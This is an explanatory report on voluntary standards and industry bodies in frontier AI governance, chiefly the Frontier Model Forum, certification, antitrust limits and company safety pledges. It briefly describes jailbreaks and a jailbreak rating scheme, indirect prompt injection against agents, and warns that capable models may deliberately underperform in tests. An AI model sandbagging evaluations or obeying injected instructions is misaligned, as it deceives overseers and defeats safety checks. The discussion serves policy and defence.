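# Voluntary Technical Standards and Industry Bodies in the Governance of Frontier AI

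## What voluntary standards are and how they are supposed to create trust

A voluntary technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how to build, measure, manage or test something, which no law requires companies to follow. Manufacturers have used such standards for well over a century, for screw threads, electrical wiring and much else. Since 2023, they have also become one of the main instruments for governing the most capable AI systems. Companies, industry groups and government agencies have written down how a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and decide whether to release it. Supporters expect this work to make the systems safer and to give people outside the companies grounds to trust them, though a standard can do either without the other.

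"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. Where the frontier begins determines which companies a standard or law covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best as frontier AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review).

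That number is out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Measuring ability directly is also difficult. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

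### Standards and the checks behind them

US federal agencies use the definition of a standard in Circular A-119, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on using standards (OMB, 2016). The definition covers rules for products and production methods, management practices, terminology and test methods, but excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. A company's promise to develop AI responsibly is therefore not a standard under this definition, though a published test procedure could be. One example is a test described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which novices attempt a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help.

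OMB also separates performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method open, from prescriptive standards, which fix the design or procedure. It tells agencies to prefer performance standards where they can. Performance standards are hard to write for frontier AI because the tests that would measure the result are still weak. Brundage and colleagues cite poor test quality, test material that has leaked into training data, and doubt about whether tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

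Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies this work by who does it. A company's own statement that it meets the requirements is a declaration, while the same statement from an independent body with no interest as a user is a certification. Customers may also run their own checks. A consultant who works under the company's control counts as part of the company. Accreditation is a statement by an authoritative body that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but neither certifies nor accredits, as its guide *How to verify an accredited certification* explains.

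A standard for electric kettles, for example, sets limits on how hot the handle may get and describes a test for the insulation. The manufacturer can test the kettle itself and declare that it passes, or pay an outside laboratory to test it and certify the result with a mark on the base. An accreditation body examines the laboratory, so the shopper only needs to recognise the mark. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if buyers avoid goods without it. However, according to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity such as this mark gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

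### Who writes, who pays, who decides

Four kinds of organisation produce standards for frontier AI, and the differences between them matter more than the similar look of their documents.

| Kind of body | Who writes | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards development organisation, such as ISO | Committees of experts from companies, governments and universities | The experts' employers, members' dues, sales of standards | Members, through a formal consensus procedure |
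| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and those of its member companies | Member companies | Usually the member companies |
| Self-regulatory organisation, such as the US body that oversees brokers | Its staff and committees | The firms it oversees | Its board, often under a government agency |
| Government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Public officials, usually after consulting industry | Taxpayers | The government |

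OMB expects a consensus body to admit all interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, answer objections and hear appeals. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. This process takes time, which is a problem when developers release new models every few months. An industry body can move faster because only its members have to agree, but that also means the people who bear the risks have no vote. Government institutes have a public mandate, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow the technology.

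A self-regulatory organisation adds enforcement, since it can discipline the firms that fund it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working with the other two companies on a body of this type. An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would have several government-authorised private bodies compete to write standards and audit developers. It argues that competition will produce better ways to govern. But if developers can choose their overseer, competition could just as easily reward the most lenient one.

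### From standard to trust

Voluntary standards are supposed to create trust in five steps. Experts agree on a practice, companies adopt it, someone checks whether they follow it, and the checker publishes the result. Customers, governments and the public then trust the companies more or less based on that result.

Without an agreed practice, evaluators have nothing to check a company against, and each company can choose a test it will pass. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI was close to this condition at the end of 2025, because standards were only beginning to form and evaluators worked under one-off confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. If experts agree on a practice but only some companies adopt it, those companies bear the burden of following it while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

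If no one checks whether a company follows a standard it has adopted, outsiders have only the company's word. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. A check by someone who depends on the company may be little better. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluation has a similar problem. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026) that AI companies have in many cases paid their reviewers for testing services and hired away the reviewers' staff with better pay.

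A check can make a model safer even if nobody publishes the result. Government testers in Britain and the United States, for example, have found faults that developers fixed before release. But unpublished checks give outsiders no reason to change their minds about a model. More often, the public sees part of the result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still cannot check much of the reasoning.

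The chain can also fail because of how customers respond to the checker's findings. If they buy the same products whatever the checker finds, a company gains nothing by passing. If they read too much into a pass, they will take risks the checker never meant to endorse. Financial auditors have struggled with this second problem for decades, because much of the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

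### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that justifies that attitude. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates the two because trust also depends on other factors, including the person's expertise and personality. A company can therefore gain trust without improving its product, and improving the product may not increase trust.

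*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that people would trust the system more or less if its trustworthiness changed. If people would trust a worse system just as much, their trust is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be fine. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them not to use it. Distrust can also be warranted, and a standard that led the public to avoid a dangerous product would be working as intended. A rise in trust recorded by surveys therefore doesn't prove that a standard has worked.

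*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if they don't understand it. The aim is "calibrated" trust, meaning confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do.

People outside a frontier AI company cannot tell how much to trust it by using its products. Chatting with a model reveals almost nothing about whether a determined user could get its help with a weapon, or whether a thief could copy it. Companies keep many of the details confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of the safeguards would help people break them. The details also take expertise to interpret. Some of the riskiest systems may run only inside the company, and Brundage and colleagues warn that more capable models may deliberately perform below their ability in tests. Anthropic's *Measurements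 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs.

A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay extra for care, so the careful firm loses business. Economists call this adverse selection. An outside check is meant to correct it, but it works only if careless firms tend to fail the check.

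An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are 200 developers, half of them careful and half careless, and an outsider cannot tell which is which. Before any check, the outsider's confidence that a given firm is careful should be 50%. Now suppose an auditor passes 95% of the careful firms and 80% of the careless ones. That makes 95 careful firms and 80 careless firms with a certificate, and the chance that a certified firm is careful is

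95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%.

The certificate has moved a reasonable person by about four points. If a stricter auditor passes the same 95 careful firms but only 20 of the careless ones, the figure becomes

95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%.

The careful firms have not changed. Even if the lenient auditor had passed all 100 of them, confidence would have risen only to about 56%. A pass is informative almost entirely because of the careless firms that fail.

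The two certificates may look identical, so an outsider who sees only that a company has passed cannot tell 54% from 83%. If every applicant passes, either every firm is careful or the check is easy. Publishing failures as well as passes would help, and so would grading the checks themselves. Brundage and colleagues attempt this with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of late 2025 at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

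### Why safety standards are harder to keep than plug standards

Much of the good reputation of voluntary standards comes from interoperability standards, which let one company's products work with another's. A lamp maker follows the standard for plugs because a lamp that does not fit the socket will not sell. Inspectors are unnecessary because customers discover the fault as soon as they try to plug in the lamp.

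Safety standards lack this automatic penalty. The company pays for the precautions now, much of the benefit goes to other people, and a breach can stay hidden until something goes wrong. A company can therefore gain by claiming to comply while skipping the expensive parts, especially when it is competing to release the next model. So the quick adoption of a common format for connecting AI models to other software is weak evidence that companies will follow a common rule on when to hold a model back.

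However, one firm's accident can hurt all its competitors. After the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread across companies and lasted for years, and the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power as a whole. Frontier AI developers therefore have an interest in one another's safety. This gives them a reason to write standards together, but each still saves money if only the others comply.

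### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Outside pressure can change that calculation, and it reaches companies by several routes.

- In procurement, large buyers can favour certified systems, a signal that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) regards as the catalyst for wide certification, and OMB already directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing unless law or practicality prevents it.
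- In a private contract, a customer can make independent testing a condition of sale, as the National Academies note of manufactured goods.
- Insurers can offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, or refuse to cover AI risks at all, as Brundage and colleagues report that some already do.
- In a liability case, a court can take a recognised standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, which leaves a company that ignored it with a harder defence.
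- By statute, legislators can attach duties or benefits to a standard: the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the formal name of SB 53, makes large developers publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus practices, and European Union law presumes that companies following certain European standards comply with the matching legal requirements.

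## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of six American developers, is the body most likely to write down the industry-consensus practices that SB 53 mentions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023. They named an executive director that October, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five longer technical reports.

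The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share information. Its work concentrates on threats to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. None of the mandates covers inspecting a company, ruling on whether it has followed a practice, or punishing it if it hasn't. The Forum is therefore an industry body without the disciplinary powers of a self-regulatory organisation.

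### Membership, money and control

The executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that year the Forum announced a new scheme for rating attacks on AI safeguards, and the announcement included statements from executives at every member except Meta. The Forum has not announced that Meta has left. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

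An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can still qualify. Under the safety conditions on the Forum's *Membership* page, the applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, support outside research, and have a review process that may delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of funding.

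These conditions are sensible, but they apply when a member joins, and the page describes no later check that the member still meets them. A review process that "may" stop a release also satisfies the criterion even if it never stops one.

Member fees fund the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million (about $500,000 per member) for 2025. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending. This budget supports only a small staff, and the Forum draws on its member companies for technical expertise.

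The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations exist to promote their members' common interests and are legally allowed to lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying and describes its work as a public benefit.

Each company has one seat on the operating board, which has no independent members. Most board members work on policy. Anthropic's seat, for example, belongs to its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's to its head of national security policy. The founders had also planned to appoint an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Frontier Model Forum's early *Our purpose* page. The current description of the Forum's governance mentions only the director and the operating board.

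The Frontier Model Forum divides its day-to-day work into five workstreams, which its *Updates* page lists as biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. In the biology workstream, specialists from inside and outside the companies met regularly, and their discussions informed three briefs. One brief sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: what the public may see, what only trusted experts should see, and what a company should keep to itself.

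### What the technical reports recommend

The Forum's most substantial publications concern frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Its series of technical reports on these frameworks began in April 2025 with a report on capability assessments. Reports on thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments followed that summer.

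The latest in the series, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), describes what a framework should include. The company first identifies a key risk, such as a model that helps criminals break into a water utility. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers closer scrutiny or stronger protection, and tests whether the model has reached it. If the model has, and could enable serious harm without further protection, the company adds safeguards before going ahead. The framework should also include provisions for governing the process.

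This sets the order of the work but not how high the threshold should be. One company might set its threshold at the ability to help a novice write working malware, and another at the ability to shut down a power grid unaided. Both would have every component on the list, but they would restrict very different models. The Forum acknowledges in the report that setting thresholds for cyber risk, evaluating models against them and developing mitigations can be challenging.

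Tests also go out of date. In the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic's Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. A company that had tied its threshold to CyBench would need a new test. Meserole recommended combining several methods, including expert exercises and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

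On its *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* page, the Frontier Model Forum calls its first technical report "a snapshot of current practices". The report is useful to a new developer or a regulator trying to learn how the leading companies work, but it puts less pressure on those companies because they already do what it describes.

Members have followed the advice, at least on paper. According to the cyber report, all of them have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But publishing such guidelines was already a condition of joining. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk management standards, found concrete mechanisms in the frameworks, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. It found incident-reporting channels and external assessments in only some cases, two months after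 the Forum published its report on third-party assessments.

The Forum has published no audit of whether its members apply their frameworks when a lucrative model is ready for release.

A newer document is closer to a technical standard in the strict sense, since it offers a common method of measurement. It concerns jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak in four categories:

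- capability gain
- capability scope
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

The combined scores determine the jailbreak's tier. Suppose one technique takes an expert days to set up and produces only a textbook account of a known software flaw, while another is a short paragraph that anyone can paste in to make the model write working attacks on many kinds of system. Both count as successful jailbreaks, and without a common scale two companies might describe them in the same words. The ratings should help a security team fix the second one first.

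The Forum calls this version of its jailbreak rating scheme preliminary and has asked for public comments by December 21, 2026. It still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger. If the scheme passes those tests, outsiders will have a better way to compare reported failures. Each company would still decide how quickly to repair a jailbreak and whether to disclose it.

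The Forum's issue briefs are shorter and more general. One of them, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which participants warn one another about possible dangers. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

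The Forum's main recommendation is to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. It argues that companies will tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report them. It therefore recommends that reporting rules define incidents narrowly, with concrete thresholds, and leave near-misses to voluntary channels. The Forum also wants deadlines that give companies time to investigate, and a role for the companies subject to the rules in writing the definitions.

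There is a good argument for this, since a regulator flooded with false alarms could miss a serious one. However, the recommendations also suit the Forum's members, because they would keep most near-misses from regulators. American pilots, by contrast, can report near-misses in confidence to NASA, which publishes the reports with the names removed. The brief cites aviation as a source of lessons but doesn't propose a similar public database, or a threshold or deadline of its own.

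### How members share information

The Forum's own voluntary channel dates from March 2025, when its members signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. All six belong to it. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and how they work.
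- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or acting without human control.

If one member discovers a jailbreak that makes its model give detailed help with a pathogen, it must first establish that the discovery belongs to one of the three categories. It can then share the details with other members over the Forum's confidential channel, which has rules to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The other companies can test the jailbreak on their own models and fix any that are vulnerable.

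The agreement also restricts how recipients use the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model or to generate training examples that close a known gap. It may also use the information to improve its monitoring or incident response plans. The list does not include using the information to make a product more attractive to customers.

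The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* covers the first year of its information-sharing channel. Members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to invite other frontier AI companies to take part and to build channels with governments where needed.

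The Forum says that the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements across its member firms. That's plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one model may well work on another, and sending a warning takes little effort. But the Forum doesn't say in the update how many warnings members sent, how quickly anyone acted on them, or whether all six companies contributed.

Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how long a fix typically takes without describing any weaknesses.

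### What antitrust law allows

The Forum's members compete for the same customers, and American law limits what competitors may agree to. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A business that loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

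Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might do unsafe work on structures such as bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that courts must judge the effect on competition and that only Congress can decide that competition is bad for a particular industry.

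Companies can also break the law by writing a standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust claims, even though many state and local governments wrote the code into law.

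Antitrust law favours modest agreements between frontier AI companies over ambitious ones. Six companies can agree on a way to measure whether a model helps with virology, because each remains free to decide how to act on the result. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score until all six have safeguards ready would do more for safety, but it would also restrict what the companies sell and when, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Three of the members run the largest cloud computing businesses in the West, so a joint refusal to serve a careless developer could look like a boycott.

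The law helps explain why the Forum shares only three kinds of information and lists the permitted uses so carefully. It also makes sanctions risky, because a group of leading companies that expelled or penalised a competitor for poor safety could be accused of using safety as a pretext.

Safety and commercial interests are hardest to separate with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Meserole told Congress that distillation is a security concern because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it if its maker releases it openly. The companies also have a financial interest in stopping it. Tech Brew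 reports that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

A warning that a group of fake accounts is copying a model's hacking skills is clearly useful for security, and it also helps protect the companies from a cheaper competitor. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. His request suggests that the companies are unsure what the law allows.

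### The AI Safety Fund

Much of the Forum's scientific work consists of funding outside research. The four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. According to the annual report, the fund is worth $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000 each. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, an average of about $470,000.

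One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. This knowledge matters because a person following published instructions may still fail when an experiment goes wrong. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps an attacker would need to take. At the end of 2025, its publications were awaiting a review of whether they would be dangerous.

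Each project produced a test that a standards body can use, because different evaluators can run it on different models. Regulators and academic researchers, as well as the companies, can get SecureBio's questions and check a model against them.

The fund is less independent than it was. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over and awarded the second round of grants itself. An association that AI developers control now chooses who receives money to design tests for AI developers. The annual report mentions no separate panel to select the grantees. Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured lenient researchers, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to embarrass it.

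### From the Forum's papers to standards and laws

The Forum's recommendations can gain force if a government or a formal standards body adopts them. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the Forum submitted five formal comments to the US government, four of them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or its centre now called CAISI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) concerned a planned standard for testing and evaluating AI systems. The Forum offered NIST the consensus its members had reached in its technical reports. NIST uses such comments to revise its draft, which it then plans to submit to a private standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. A practice first agreed among six companies could therefore become a standard with much wider authority. The comments are public, so anyone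 can compare what the Forum asked for with the final text.

The Forum's influence is difficult to prove when other organisations make the same recommendations. In March 2026 it responded to questions from CAISI about the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. One danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), the Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike were among the respondents who argued that defences inside the model are insufficient and that agents also need at least one deterministic control, meaning one that works the same way every time. Because they all took this position, CAISI's adoption of the idea could not be credited to the Forum alone.

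On June 4, 2026, Meserole spoke for the Forum before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. He said that the hacking abilities of the newest models were a real threat, particularly to small water, energy and healthcare operators, but should not have surprised anyone. As evidence, he cited a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%.

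He also said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". The Forum runs one of the existing channels. The advice may be good and may not legally count as lobbying, but it is a view on policy from an organisation with an interest in the outcome. Google, which helps to fund the Forum, also had a witness at the hearing, according to the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Legis1, which covers Congress, reported that Democrats on the subcommittee called the government's own voluntary arrangement for access to frontier models dangerously insufficient.

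In the same months, INCITS, an information technology standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), started INCITS 594, a project to write a framework for managing the risks particular to frontier AI. The project is the most promising route to a formal standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part. Meserole endorsed the project in that announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a session on it at its July conference, with panellists from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

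INCITS 594 overlaps heavily in subject with the Forum's technical reports, and Meserole described the project to Congress as part of an effort to standardise frontier AI frameworks. But neither he nor ANSI said that the committee had adopted any of the Forum's text. Legislation so far has not explicitly adopted it either. SB 53 refers to industry-consensus best practices without naming an organisation to define them.

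### Who should set the bar

Critics can object that the Forum's members choose who joins, decide how demanding its advice should be, and face no penalty for ignoring it. These weaknesses reinforce one another, because a company that dislikes a strict proposal can object to it on the board and, if it is adopted anyway, disregard it and keep its seat.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, has proposed keeping the frameworks but taking the final judgment away from the companies. The federal government would set minimum standards for frameworks, and independent assessors would check whether developers met them. The government would also receive confidential information about models that companies use only internally. ARI's president, Brad Carson, compared AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which follow federal rules. Three of the Forum's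 founders seem to accept that something is missing. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan a separate body modelled on the one that polices American brokers.

The best argument for letting developers write the standards is that they know things outsiders don't. They work with models months before the public sees them. They have records of real attempts to misuse their products and know which safeguards failed and what it took to repair them. An outsider might require a test that no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, or a safeguard that attackers have already learned to avoid. Brundage and colleagues doubt whether governments can hire enough specialists, which supports this argument.

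However, part of the developers' advantage comes from secrecy. Outsiders know less about jailbreaks and internal models because companies don't tell them, and so far only members can use the Forum's private channel. Governments could narrow the gap by requiring access. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government safety institutes are well placed to contribute because they have their own technical experts and can bring the parties together. The Forum already relies on outsiders for some of its best material. SecureBio wrote the virology test, and external biosafety experts joined the working groups.

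Technical knowledge is also enough to settle only some of the questions in a standard. A developer's engineers may be the best judges of whether a test accurately measures hacking ability, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra risk of a cyberattack a hospital should accept so that a model can go on sale in March instead of June. The hospital has a stake in that decision but no vote in the Forum. INCITS 594 could give it a vote if hospitals and other likely victims send representatives to the committee and developers bring their test results.

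## Company pledges to governments and how far they were kept

Frontier AI developers have also made promises directly to governments. Fifteen companies gave the White House a set of commitments in 2023, and sixteen agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of talks convened by King Charles III, appeared on December 4, 2026. All three are voluntary and include no penalties.

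| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, plus Apple in 2024 | 16, plus four later | Staff of at least six took part; no list of signatories |
| Main promise | Test models, guard them against theft, report on them publicly | Publish a safety framework and hold back any model whose risks exceed its limits | Keep AI safe and humans accountable |
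| Deadline | None | The French summit of February 2025 | None |
| Outside check | None | None required | None |

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments:

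- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and have outsiders do the same ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses
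- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to it

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in developers who were catching up. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the commitments.

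Companies promised more in the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine had already made promises to the White House. The others were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

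Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without further protection, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text from the official source.

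That is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models, so a company that allows no outside assessment can comply by saying so. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

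The Dumfries House Principles are closer to a statement of values than to a pledge. King Charles met AI executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at his Scottish estate in September 2026. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. Several of the ten principles are too general to break, such as the one describing AI as an essential engine of human progress.

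A few passages are more specific. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. A company that sold software to make those decisions without a human would clearly violate the text.

It is less clear which companies have accepted the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names those companies and Amazon only as participants' employers, and Faisal notes that the document has no list of signatories. Ditchley did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles would not count as a technical standard under the US budget office's definition,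 which excludes codes of ethics.

Around the launch of the principles, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers would still have to put them into practice by testing and monitoring systems and making clear who is accountable at each stage. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said that companies cannot carry on as if they get to decide what happens, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

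### From the Seoul pledge to published frameworks

The Seoul pledge produced safety frameworks that outsiders can read and compare. METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, before the summit, and Anthropic published its first that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. Ten were original Seoul signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic, a developer of coding models.

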